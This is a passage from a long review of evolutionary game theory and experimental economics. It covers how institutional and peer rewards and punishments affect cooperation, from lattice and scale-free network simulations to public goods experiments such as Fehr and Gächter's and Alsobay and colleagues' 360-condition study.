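3. Each player may copy a neighbour. Under the deterministic rule, players copy whichever neighbour scored highest. Under the noisy rule, they pick a neighbour at random and copy it with the Fermi probability. Network studies usually describe the noise by K, which is 1/β.

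### What clusters change

Many lattice studies use a simplified game in which two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who exploits a cooperator earns b, and every other payoff is 0. With b = 1.8 in a well-mixed population, a defector earns 1.8 times as much as a cooperator, whatever the fraction of cooperators.

On a lattice, cooperators can do better by clustering. A cooperator on the straight edge of a cluster has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector facing it has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1.8. Under the deterministic rule, that defector switches to cooperation and the cluster grows.

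A single defector inside a cluster has four cooperating neighbours and earns 7.2, while each neighbour earns 3. The neighbours copy the defector, so defection spreads from inside the cluster. An institution on a lattice therefore has to deal with the best-placed defectors, who earn far more than the average one.

### Paying everybody or only the border

In *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies* (2018), Han, Lynch and colleagues simulated 10,000 players and compared two ways of choosing whom to reward. Under the global rule, the institution pays every cooperator if the number of cooperators in the population is at or below a threshold. Under the local rule, it pays a cooperator only if at most $n_C$ of its four neighbours cooperate. With $n_C$ = 4 it pays every cooperator, and with $n_C$ = 3 it pays only those on the border, who have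 at least one defecting neighbour.

The size of reward needed under the deterministic rule follows from a few local patterns. Suppose that the institution pays everybody who cooperates. A lone defector earns 4b and each of its neighbours earns 3 + θ, so the defector switches only if

$$\theta > 4b-3 = 4.2$$

When θ is between 3.2 and 4.2, nobody changes strategy. The lone defector earns more than its neighbours, so it keeps defecting. Those neighbours keep cooperating because they can also see cooperators deeper in the cluster who earn 4 + θ, more than the defector. The institution therefore keeps paying nearly the whole population. When θ is below 3.2, defection spreads.

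A lattice can therefore increase the reward an institution must offer. In a well-mixed population with the same four games per round, any reward above 4(b − 1) = 3.2 makes cooperating more profitable than defecting on average. The threshold rises to 4.2 on the lattice because deterministic players copy the defector with the highest payoff instead of an average one.

If the institution pays only border cooperators, the required reward is higher still. A cooperator with two defecting neighbours earns 2 + θ, which must match the 7.2 earned by a well-placed defector, so θ must be at least 4b − 2 = 5.2. When θ is between 4.2 and 5.2, the population cycles under this rule, and paying every cooperator is cheaper. Above 5.2, paying only border cooperators costs much less, because the bill shrinks as defectors disappear, whereas the bill for paying every cooperator grows until the last defector has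 gone.

Stricter conditions fail. If the institution pays only cooperators with at most two cooperating neighbours, the population settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors that the institution has to support indefinitely. The global rule reaches high cooperation only if its threshold is above about 85% of the population. With a lower threshold, payments repeatedly stop when cooperation rises past it and restart when cooperation falls, much as in the stop-early schemes for well-mixed populations.

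Noise makes full cooperation easier to reach, though convergence takes longer. At K = 0.3, a reward of 3 was enough, because players sometimes copy a neighbour who earned less, which breaks up the cycles and frozen patterns. At this reward, the total cost was about 220,000 when only players at the border were paid and about 2.1 million when everybody was.

The true difference is larger than this factor of ten. The simulations contain no mutation, so the institution stops paying once everybody cooperates. From then on, an institution that had promised to reward all cooperators would owe another 30,000 per round, while one that rewards only the border would owe nothing, which is also the main advantage of punishment.

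The local rule requires knowing what everybody's neighbours do. Two other, more refined rules also use each player's score and pay a cooperator just enough to overtake its best-earning defecting neighbour. They cost only slightly less than the local rule, so the extra information is probably not worth much.

### The best spend for cost and for welfare

In their 2025 paper on structured populations, Nguyen and colleagues repeated these simulations and also measured social welfare. They tried efficiencies of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and ran each simulation for 50 rounds.

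Paying only cooperators at the border was the cheapest way to get high cooperation. Once the reward was large enough, it produced about as much cooperation as paying every cooperator. Paying every cooperator gave the highest welfare at all three efficiencies, but at spending levels that did not minimise cost.

The cheapest reward and the best reward for welfare also differed within a single rule. Among the rewards that kept more than 90% of players cooperating under the border rule, the cheapest was about 2.6 and the best for welfare was about 3.0, or 15% higher. Both are far below the 5.2 that deterministic copying requires, so they probably come from runs with noisy copying. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap when the institution paid everybody.

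At an efficiency of 1, a larger reward that brings in cooperators sooner raises welfare however much it costs. But the gain from a reward of 3.0 instead of 2.6 may be small. A pair of cooperators earns 2 in total and a mixed pair earns 1.8, so an isolated defector lowers the population's total payoff by only 0.8 from the 40,000 it earns under full cooperation.

The welfare ranking of the two rules also depends on when payments stop. In the simulations, they stop once the last defector switches. If they continued, rewarding 10,000 cooperators with 4.5 each at an efficiency of 0.5 would waste 22,500 per round, more than half of what their cooperation produces, and paying everybody would do far worse than paying only the border.

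### The cheapest constant incentive

Some results for networks can be derived with pair approximation, which tracks how often cooperators and defectors are neighbours instead of where each player is. *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the donation game on regular networks, where every player has the same number of neighbours k. The paper assumes weak selection and, like the 2019 work on optimal control, an institution that minimises its squared spending, accumulated until cooperation reaches a target.

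They worked out the cheapest incentive for four update rules:

- Death-birth: a random player gives up its strategy, and its neighbours compete to replace it in proportion to their fitness.
- Imitation: the same, except that the player's own strategy also competes.
- Birth-death: the population's fitter players are more likely to reproduce, and the copy replaces a random neighbour.
- Pairwise comparison: a random player compares itself with one neighbour, as under the Fermi rule.

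The table shows the results for b = 2, c = 1 and four neighbours. Incentives are per game, so a player who qualifies receives or loses four times the amount each round. The last column gives the accumulated squared cost of the best incentive relative to its value under death-birth updating.

| Update rule | Smallest sufficient incentive | With b = 2, c = 1, k = 4 | Cheapest incentive | Relative cost |
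|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | c − b/k | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Imitation | c − b/(k + 2) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.4 |
| Birth-death | c | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Pairwise comparison | c | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4 |

The cheapest incentive is always twice the smallest sufficient one, as in well-mixed populations, and it stays constant over time, so the institution doesn't have to monitor the population. Under death-birth updating, cooperators need no incentive if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours, k. More neighbours raise the required incentive because the clusters' advantage, b/k, shrinks.

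Under pairwise comparison, clustering doesn't help cooperators. When a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has. But the defector also receives a benefit from the cooperator it is competing with, so the two effects cancel and the cooperator still has to make up the full cost c. Under death-birth updating, the neighbours of a player who dies compete for its place. They need not be neighbours of each other, so a cooperator doesn't necessarily help its rival directly.

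The network and the update rule multiply the costs of reward and punishment by the same factor, so which is cheaper depends only on the initial share of cooperators and the share of defectors the institution will tolerate at the end. Punishment is cheaper if the first is larger than the second. With a target of 99% cooperation, reward is cheaper only if fewer than 1% cooperate at the start. Starting from 50%, reward costs about 18 times as much as punishment on the squared measure and about six times as much in money. The comparison again omits the institution's spending after it reaches the target.

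*Decentralized Incentives for General Well-Being in Networked Public Goods Game* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern for locally organised incentives in the public goods game. Reward costs less than punishment when initial cooperation is below a threshold, and punishment costs less above it.

Wang, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games*, study an institution that devotes a fixed share p of each incentive to reward and the rest to punishment. The share affects the institution's cost but not how cooperation spreads. Going from 1% to 99% cooperation, an even split costs 36% less than reward or punishment alone. If 10% cooperate at the start, the best share for reward is about 16%, and above about 21% initial cooperation any reward adds to the cost. (These figures come from the paper's cost function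 because its explicit formula for the best share contradicts its theorem for the even split.) A fixed mixture saves much less than switching from reward to punishment halfway, which would cost 89% less than either incentive alone when going from 1% to 99% cooperation.

### An institution that pays or punishes the enforcers

The 2026 co-evolution paper by Nguyen and colleagues combines peer and institutional incentives. Plain cooperators, defectors, peer punishers and peer rewarders start in equal numbers on a lattice of 10,000 players. They play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0). Peer punishers and rewarders pay up to 3 to change a neighbour's payoff by up to 3. The institution spends 1 per targeted player at an efficiency of 1, and may reward any combination of the three cooperative types or punish any combination of defectors, punishers and rewarders.

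Rewarding plain cooperators produced the same level of cooperation as having no institution, and sometimes made cooperation decline faster. Rewarding both punishers and rewarders produced the most cooperation, and rewarding only punishers worked better than rewarding only rewarders. Rewarding plain cooperators as well as these two groups lowered cooperation. These differences appeared only when peer incentives were strong. With a peer cost of 0.6 and an impact of 0.4 or 1, cooperation fell to about zero under every policy.

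The payoffs at the corner of a cluster explain most of this. A corner player has two neighbours of its own type and two defectors, while each defector next to it has one cooperative neighbour and three defecting ones. The table gives their scores for a peer cost of 0.6 and an impact of 3, with the corner player's score first in each cell.

| Cluster of | No institution | Corner player receives 1 | Defector loses 1 |
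|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperators | 6; 8 | 7; 8 | 6; 7 |
| Punishers | 4.8; 5 | 5.8; 5 | 4.8; 4 |
| Rewarders | 10.8; 8 | 11.8; 8 | 10.8; 7 |

Clusters of plain cooperators lose their corners to defectors, and a subsidy of 1 is too small to prevent this. Punishers earn almost as much as the defectors next to them, so the same subsidy is enough to put them ahead. With a peer impact of 1 instead of 3, the defector still earns more in every cell of the table.

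Clusters of rewarders can hold their corners without a subsidy, but plain cooperators can replace them from within. A plain cooperator among four rewarders earns 24, while each of those rewarders earns at most 18.6. This is the second-order free rider problem in its most expensive form, and a subsidy of 1 is far too small to solve it. Punishers earn only 0.6 less than plain cooperators per defecting neighbour, so a subsidy of 1 gives them the advantage along a straight edge. That advantage disappears if the institution also pays plain cooperators.

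Institutional punishment raised cooperation only when its targets included defectors, and punishing defectors alone worked best. As the last column shows, a fine of 1 also gives punishers the advantage at the corner. Punishing peer punishers, alone or together with rewarders, reduced cooperation almost to zero, below its level without an institution, because it removed cooperators who were holding defectors back. Punishing rewarders alone did less damage. When the institution punished defectors and one type of enforcer, the other type took over the surviving clusters, and clusters of punishers kept about twice as much cooperation as clusters of rewarders.

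Punishing defectors only slowed the decline in cooperation. With a peer cost of 0.6 and an impact of 3, the best policy kept less than a third of the initial cooperation. Because three of the four starting types cooperate, that is less than a quarter of the population.

Rewarders matter most for welfare. With the same cost and impact, two neighbouring rewarders earn 10.8 between them, compared with 6 for two plain cooperators or two punishers. A punisher and a defector together earn 1.4, less than the 2 that two defectors earn. Nguyen and colleagues report that raising the peer cost from 0 to 1 cancels all the welfare gained by raising the impact from 2 to 3. This is expected, since each peer reward adds its impact minus its cost. Once rewarders were present, punishers added almost nothing to welfare.

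Paying enforcers raised both cooperation and welfare, but paying plain cooperators left welfare flat or lowered it. Punishing rewarders reduced welfare about twice as much as punishing punishers. Punishing only punishers cost little because few of them survived. When the institution also punished defectors, punishers became more common, so it spent more on punishing them. Punishing defectors had the largest and most variable effect on welfare. It raises welfare where it protects clusters, but where most players defect, each fine destroys 2 units of welfare.

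The advice to punish defectors and never the enforcers has a clear mechanism and probably holds beyond this model. The finding that subsidies for plain cooperators don't work is less general. In this game, a defector who meets four cooperators gets 8 more than a cooperator would, and the subsidy is only 1. A subsidy above 2 would save the corner in the table. In the simulations by Han, Lynch and colleagues, larger rewards for plain cooperators produced full cooperation.

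The reported cooperation levels may not be final, because cooperation declined slowly throughout the 100,000-step simulations. If each step gives one player a chance to update, as the slow pace suggests, each player had only about ten chances, and longer runs could end with less cooperation.

### Networks with hubs

Real networks are rarely as regular as a lattice. In a scale-free network, most players have a few neighbours, while a small number of hubs have very many. In *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?*, Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023) tested the global and local payment rules, and a rule that pays only well-connected cooperators, on scale-free networks of 5,000 players.

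Spreading small rewards over many cooperators often produced less cooperation than no rewards at all. The payments keep isolated cooperators alive in areas full of defectors. The defectors exploit them, earn high scores and spread into larger cooperative clusters that they could not otherwise have invaded. Cooperation then rises and falls in cycles while the institution keeps paying. Because hubs already support a good deal of cooperation without rewards, adding rewards can increase it only slightly and may reduce it substantially.

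To succeed, the institution had to pay nearly all cooperators or make very large individual payments, often orders of magnitude above those needed on the lattice. Where a player's neighbours tended to be neighbours of each other, small incentives were often enough under deterministic copying, but noisy copying brought back some of the exploitation.

Which players to reward also depends on the game. In the public goods game, *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments* (2014) found that hubs should receive larger rewards than other players when the multiplication factor is high. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) found that networks in which some players have far more neighbours than others can harm cooperation, particularly when players update by noisy local comparison.

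These results seem to conflict with the 2023 paper on optimal incentives in structured populations, whose simulations confirmed the same cheap, constant incentives on scale-free networks. The likely reason is that those simulations used very weak selection, under which a hub's very high score hardly makes its strategy more attractive. In Cimpeanu and colleagues' simulations, players copy the highest scorer or respond strongly to score differences, so one badly placed reward can spread defection through a whole neighbourhood.

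## Experiments in which people reward or punish each other

Experiments can show whether people are willing to pay to reward or punish others, and how the targets respond. Simulated players follow whatever copying rule the modeller gives them, whereas people in a laboratory make their own decisions, influenced by their tempers, habits and ideas of fairness.

### A second stage after the game

In the standard experiment, four people play anonymously at computers for real money and receive 20 tokens each per round. Every token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each member, so r is 1.6 and contributing a token leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. Each member earns 32 tokens if all four contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A free rider among three full contributors earns 44. In the second stage, members see what each of the others contributed and can pay to change one another's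 earnings.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999; journal version 2000) let players buy punishment points, each of which removed 10% of the target's earnings for the round. The first two points cost 1 token each and later ones cost more, with ten points costing 30 tokens in total. When three players contribute and one free-rides, one point from each contributor is enough to deter the free rider, whose earnings fall from 44 to 30.8, below the 32 from cooperating.

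The 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Forty of them stayed in the same group, and the other 72 joined a new random group every round. The table gives their average contributions out of 20.

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
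| Fixed | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players punished those who contributed less than the others, and punished them more the further they fell short. In fixed groups, 89% of the punished under-contributors gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. In two extra sessions, where no two people met twice, players still punished free riders about as heavily, even in the last round, although selfish players would never pay to punish strangers they won't meet again.

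Earnings improved much more slowly than contributions. In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Fixed groups with punishment earned more than those without it from the fourth round, but groups that changed every round needed nine rounds to get ahead. In the last round, the lead was about 20% for fixed groups and 10% for changing ones. The higher contributions alone would have produced leads of about 41% and 30%, so the cost of punishing still used up between half and two-thirds of the gain.

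In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) set a simpler price for punishment: a player paid 1 unit to take 3 from another player. The 240 students played with new people in each of six rounds, and contributions again rose when they could punish each other.

### Whether punishment pays

In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues surveyed earlier experiments on punishment. Punishment lowered average earnings in four studies, including Fehr and Gächter's from 2002, made no significant difference to them in three, and raised them in one.

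Their own experiment, from 2008, used pairs instead of groups. In each round, 104 students from the Boston area could cooperate by paying 1 to give their partner 2 (or 3 in a second version), or defect by taking 1 from the partner. After every round there was a 75% chance of another. Some students could also pay 1 to make the partner lose 4. This option raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of decisions in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second. Average earnings did not change significantly in either.

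This follows from the payoffs. In the first version, each act of cooperation added 1 to the pair's total, defection added nothing, and each punishment destroyed 5. Cooperation rose by 31 percentage points, which added 0.31 per decision, but people punished in 7.6% of decisions, which destroyed 0.38 per decision. In the second version, the extra cooperation added 0.33 per decision and punishment destroyed 0.29.

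Individuals who punished did badly, and the five highest earners in the first version never punished. High earners usually responded to defection by defecting, while low earners were more likely to punish. Punishing costs 1 and defecting gains 1, so a player who punishes instead of defecting earns 2 less in that round.

The finding in *Winners don't punish* doesn't necessarily apply to groups, however. *When Punishment Pays*, a theoretical study, points out that a player in a pair can retaliate against a defector simply by defecting. In a larger group, withholding contributions also hurts those who contributed, so players need a way to single out the defector. This seems to me a valid limit on the finding's scope. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) supports the finding for pairs. In this experiment, some players could punish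 more strongly than others. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated, and adding punishment brought no further benefit.

Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in groups of three. Punishment raised average earnings only in the long games, where groups that established cooperation early then had little reason to punish. The magazine Reason quotes them as writing that in the long run "the costs of punishment become negligible". According to Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, average earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth round, when players had no later rounds to consider.

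Long games do less to make punishment beneficial if punished players can retaliate. Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran 30 rounds and compared the usual form of punishment with a richer one that allowed retaliation. Groups with punishment earned more than groups without it only when players could not retaliate.

### Rewards and the value they create

Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007) compared sanctions with rewards in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*. The recipient of a reward gained exactly what the giver paid. Pal and Hilbe report that these rewards raised cooperation only temporarily. Dreber and colleagues count the sanctions in this study among those that lowered average earnings. Pal and Hilbe also cite an experiment by Vyrastekova and van Soest in which rewards worked only if they were worth more to the recipient than to the giver. In both experiments, people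 learned that they had received a reward but not who had paid for it, so giving one could not earn the giver anything in return.

In *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), 192 participants played the standard four-person public goods game for 50 rounds without knowing how many rounds there would be. They stayed with the same three people and could recognise them from one round to the next. After each round, some groups could punish, some could reward, some could do both, and control groups could do neither. A reward was worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver.

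Contributions fell over time in the control groups but stayed high in all the others, and punishment was no better than reward at keeping them high. In the second half of the game, groups that could only punish earned more than the control groups, and groups that could reward earned even more. Players rewarded each other more often and punished each other less often as the game went on.

The advantage in earnings came from the rewards themselves. When Rand and colleagues expressed earnings as a percentage of the maximum possible under each set of rules, the groups with punishment, reward or both did not differ significantly. Reward sustained the public good as well as punishment did, and it also created income, which it would not have done if each reward had been only a transfer between players.

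Giving players both options did not raise contributions further. Among the 11 groups that could use both, those that rewarded more earned more, and those that punished more earned less. Groups that tended to reward good contributors also contributed more, whereas a tendency to punish low contributors made no measurable difference. Rand and colleagues conclude that reward is the better tool in repeated games. The comparison among these 11 groups is weaker evidence than the experiment as a whole, because the groups chose for themselves how much to reward and punish, and generous people may both contribute and reward.

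### Punishing people who contribute

Most of the early experiments took place in a few rich Western countries. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which a player could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member.

Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens, or about 25% to 58% of the endowment. With punishment, they ranged from 29% to 90%, so punishment widened the differences between cities. In Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, players punished almost only those who had contributed less than they had. In Muscat, Athens and Riyadh, they also spent heavily on antisocial punishment, defined here as punishing people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

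Antisocial punishment gives free riders less reason to start contributing, because contributors lose money too. In cities with more antisocial punishment, low contributors responded much less to being punished (correlation −0.87), and overall contributions were lower. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest revenge as one motive for antisocial punishment, because low contributors might guess that high contributors had punished them in the previous round. Across all cities, people who had just received punishment did spend more on antisocial punishment. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) casts doubt on whether revenge explains most antisocial punishment. Among the eight cities with low to moderate contributions and high antisocial punishment, the relationship between receiving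 punishment and punishing antisocially was statistically significant in only two. The paper also reports an experiment with 192 students in Haifa, in which players who never met the same person twice, and so could not take revenge, spent about as much on punishing high contributors as players in fixed groups did.

The paper proposes that many people punish anyone who contributes more or less than they do. In Athens, 55% of players behaved like this, compared with 10% in Boston. In most cities, few players punished only high contributors. The result from Haifa is the stronger evidence against revenge as an explanation. Each city had only about 70 players, so a real effect could easily fail to be statistically significant in a single city.

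If people mainly punish deviation, punishment strengthens whatever behavior is already normal, as in the group-structured model described earlier. That would help explain why cities that started from similar rules ended up so different.

### One game in 360 versions

Most of these experiments vary one or two features of the game and fix the rest. The meta-analysis *Reward, punishment, and cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) found that both incentives raise cooperation, with no reliable difference between their effects. But the pooled studies differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which features of the game affect the results.

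Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, varied 14 features together in a single experiment. It covered 360 conditions and 7,100 participants, who made 147,618 decisions. The preprint, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, describes the features:

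| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Group size | 2 to 20 players |
| Length | 1 to 30 rounds |
| Return to each member per coin contributed | 0.06 to 0.7 |
| Contribution | Any amount, or all or nothing |
| Framing | Coins start with the player (opt-in) or in the fund (opt-out) |
| Chat window | On or off |
| Other players' earnings | Visible or hidden |
| Identity of those who reward or punish | Revealed or hidden |
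| Number of rounds | Announced or not |
| Punishment | On or off |
| Price of one unit of reward or punishment | 1 to 4 coins |
| Impact of punishment per coin spent | 1 to 4 coins |
| Reward | On or off |
| Impact of reward per coin spent | 0.5 to 1.5 coins |

Conditions came in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. In the first wave, the researchers spread 320 conditions evenly across the possible combinations of settings and aimed for one group in each condition. This broad coverage helps to find patterns. To test whether the patterns hold in new settings, the second wave used 20 new combinations chosen at random, with 8 to 12 groups playing each one with punishment and 8 to 12 without.

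To compare games with different returns, Alsobay and colleagues measure welfare as the share of the possible gain from cooperation that a group obtains. This share, which they call normalised efficiency, is 0 if the group earns what it would with no contributions and 1 if it earns what it would with full contributions and no rewards or punishments. It is a different measure from the efficiency of an incentive in earlier sections.

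In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment and lowered the welfare measure from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second wave, contributions rose from 74% to 82% and welfare fell from 0.72 to 0.68, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. When nobody rewards or punishes, the welfare measure equals the share contributed. The extra contributions in the first wave should therefore have added about 0.07 to welfare, so the punishing itself must have lowered it by about 0.15.

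#### How wide the range really is

Effects varied widely around these averages. The headline range, from a 43% gain in welfare to a 44% loss, comes from the first wave, whose conditions Alsobay and colleagues sorted into 20 clusters of similar games. Welfare rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the best cluster and fell from 0.78 to 0.44 in the worst. In the second wave, the best case was a 29% gain, from 0.63 to 0.81, and the worst was again a 44% loss, from 0.72 to 0.40.

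The most extreme estimates probably overstate how much the effect of punishment varies. The largest and smallest of 20 noisy estimates are partly due to chance, and only about a third of the variation between settings is estimated to reflect real differences. The worst cluster's loss is about one and a half times its standard error, so on its own it could be chance, but the best cluster's gain is more than three times its standard error. Tests across all the settings still reject the hypothesis that punishment has the same effect everywhere.

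The payoffs themselves also explain part of the spread. If the fund multiplies contributions by 1.2, full cooperation gains each player only 4 coins per round, while one coin spent on punishment with an impact of 4 destroys 5 coins in total. If the fund multiplies them by 4, each player gains 60 coins, and the loss from the same punishment is small by comparison.

#### Predicting when punishment helps

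Alsobay and colleagues trained five statistical models on the first wave and used them to predict the second. Each model predicted group earnings with punishment from the features of a game and the group earnings without punishment. The best was an elastic net (a linear regression that shrinks unhelpful weights towards zero) with terms for every pair of features. It explained 53% of the variation in the new settings. Its typical error was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for always predicting the first-wave average.

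Fifty-three academics and 500 laypeople did the same task. The average forecast of either group was hardly better than the constant guess, and none of the 553 people beat the model, although the best layperson came very close. The comparison favours the model because it had learned from 150 pairs of results that the forecasters hadn't seen. Even so, expertise in the subject didn't tell people how the features combine. The test covers only 20 settings, so the size of the model's lead is uncertain.

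Alsobay and colleagues measured how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions by shuffling its values among the test settings and recording how much the error rose. Shuffling whether players had a chat window raised the error by 60%. The next most important feature, framing, raised it by 18%, and game length raised it by 11.5%. Punishment did better in every kind of game when players could communicate.

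It is less clear why chat helps, because the experiment varied only whether players could talk. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players use chat to agree on what to contribute and whom to punish, which could prevent both revenge and excessive punishment of the same person. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a simple message appealing to participants' goodwill sustained high cooperation over many rounds even without punishment.

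The effects of other features depend on one another. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat, and less so when they could see each other's earnings. Starting with the coins in the fund helped when players could withdraw any amount, but hurt when they had to take all or none of them.

The result on game length seems to conflict with Gächter, Renner and Sefton, who found that punishment was beneficial in long games even without a chat window. Their games had three players and lasted 50 rounds, while those of Alsobay and colleagues had up to 20 players and lasted at most 30 rounds. Cooperation may take longer to establish when players cannot talk, especially in big groups, but neither experiment tested this.

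#### What a reward option adds

The option to reward consistently raised the predicted earnings of groups that could punish, but it mattered much less than communication. Shuffling the data on whether groups could reward raised the prediction error by 4.6%. Players rewarded about twice as often as they punished (29,804 decisions compared with 15,471).

This result agrees with Rand and colleagues' experiment, in which groups earned more with both options than with punishment alone. It doesn't show that reward is better than punishment, because Alsobay and colleagues treat punishment as the intervention and reward as part of the setting. Rewards could help by encouraging contributions, replacing some punishment, or adding income directly when their impact exceeds 1, and the result doesn't separate these effects.

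The direct effect of rewards on earnings can be large. In one game, fifteen players used the chat to organise a ring in which everyone spent all their coins on rewarding the others in every round. They earned 27 times as much as a fully cooperative group would have earned without rewards. At an impact of 1.5, the highest in the experiment, a coin passed on ten times turns into about 58. Alsobay and colleagues removed this game as an outlier, which is reasonable for estimating the effect of punishment. The game also illustrates the problem with welfare in the models, where a sufficiently efficient reward raises total payoff without any public good.

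Over 90% of the participants were recruited through Prolific, and all of these lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Herrmann and colleagues' results suggest that punishment might do worse elsewhere. The study's four researchers also caution against treating its findings as policy advice. One of them, Abdullah Almaatouq, says in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that a policymaker should run such an experiment in the setting where the policy will apply.

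### Where people and the models differ

The experiments support the main prediction of Han and colleagues' peer models, that punishment raises cooperation more reliably than it raises welfare. They also fit the prediction that reward gives higher welfare, as long as rewards are worth more than they cost. The mechanism also looks the same, since Fehr and Gächter's groups lost from punishment at first, when free riders were common, and gained from it by the end.

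The models and experiments disagree most clearly over whether peer reward can last. In the models, rewarders die out once cooperation is common, and cooperation then dies out too. Yet in Rand and colleagues' experiment, players rewarded each other more and more over 50 rounds. The results differ because the models match anonymous players at random, so a reward brings the giver nothing, while Rand and colleagues' players could return a favour to the person who had done it. When Sefton, Shupp and Walker hid players' identities, rewards declined, as the models predict. Pal and Hilbe's model, in which recipients have a reputation for rewarding, reconciles the two results.

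People also anticipate punishment, whereas the models' players only copy higher earners. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributions jumped in the first round in which punishment became possible, before anyone had used it. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* finds the same jump in the data from 16 cities. Among players who cooperated, the first-round increase was larger than all later increases combined. These jumps suggest that copying models overstate the cost of establishing cooperation by punishment, though the 40% loss in Fehr and Gächter's first round shows that people do not adjust fully to the threat at once.

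Most models also assume that punishers always contribute and defectors never punish. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* tested this by classifying people according to how they contribute when no one can punish them. Free riders punished low contributors about as much as conditional cooperators did, and contributed more once others could punish them. Because some free riders help to pay for punishment, the second-order free rider problem may be less severe among people than in the models, at least in sessions that last an hour or two.

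In Dreber and colleagues' experiment, punishers earned less than others, so copying would gradually eliminate them, but a laboratory session ends long before that could happen. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* comes closer to the models by having each generation of participants pass advice to the next. Punishment was common in every generation when it was free. In one series where it cost 1 cent, it disappeared by the fourth generation, then returned and settled at between three and seven punishers per generation. Costly punishment can therefore persist through advice, even after it has died out once.

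The models and experiments are harder to reconcile on the size of the punishment. In the models, the impact s decides whether cooperation survives, but in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, the impact of a punishment relative to its cost was the least useful feature for predicting group earnings. They suggest that context matters more than the mechanics of punishment, or that their predictive model failed to learn the true pattern from limited data. Players could also buy as many units as they could afford, so they could make up for a weak punishment by using more of it. And a stronger punishment deters better but destroys more earnings each time somebody uses it, so the two effects could cancel in group earnings even if impact matters a great deal for cooperation.

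## Experiments with reward and punishment institutions

Players in the experiments above decided whom to reward or punish. Under laws and contracts, a rule sets the incentive in advance, and a central body often carries it out. People can also choose which rule to live under, by voting or by moving elsewhere. Studies of these cases test assumptions that nearly all the models share, especially that people copy whoever earns more, that an incentive changes payoffs without changing motives, and that the institution knows what its incentives will cost.

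### Carrots, sticks and both together

*The Carrot or the Stick* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2002) compares reward and punishment in a two-person game. A proposer splits 240 cents with a responder, who must get at least 40. The responder can then pay to raise the proposer's earnings in one version, to lower them in another, and to do either in a third. In a fourth version, the responder can do nothing. Each cent spent changes the proposer's earnings by 5 cents. Participants never meet the same partner twice.

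A proposer who offers an equal split instead of the minimum gives up 80 cents. For 16 cents, the responder can either make up for this loss with a reward or cancel the gain from a minimum offer with a punishment, so the two tools have equally strong effects on payoffs. But rewards alone had little influence on cooperation, punishments alone had some, and the two together had a dramatic effect. Responders' demand for rewards also depended on whether they could punish, which a model with a fixed reward strategy would not produce.

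*The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game* (Dong, Zhang and Tao, 2016) analyses a larger experiment in which a central institution gave the incentives. In it, 792 students in Beijing played the standard four-person public goods game for 50 rounds in fixed groups. After each round, the institution rewarded one player, punished one player, or did both. High contributors were more likely to be rewarded, and low contributors were more likely to be punished.

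Without an institution, players contributed 7.6 units on average. Rewards raised this to between 8.3 and 9.2, depending on how the size of the reward varied with the group's contributions. This increase was not statistically significant. Punishments raised contributions to between 10.8 and 12.6, and both together raised them to between 15.2 and 17.7. Contributions rose over the 50 rounds only when the institution used both.

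The ranking changes when earnings include the rewards and punishments. The table shows earnings per player per round, calculated from average contributions, for the version in which each reward or punishment is worth 20 units, or 5 per group member. The calculation assumes that the combined scheme gives one reward and one punishment every round, as its payoff formula implies, and that punishing costs the institution nothing.

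| Scheme | Average contribution | Player's earnings | Earnings minus cost of rewards | The same, if the institution keeps the fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Reward | 9.0 | 30.4 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| Punishment | 10.8 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 26.5 |
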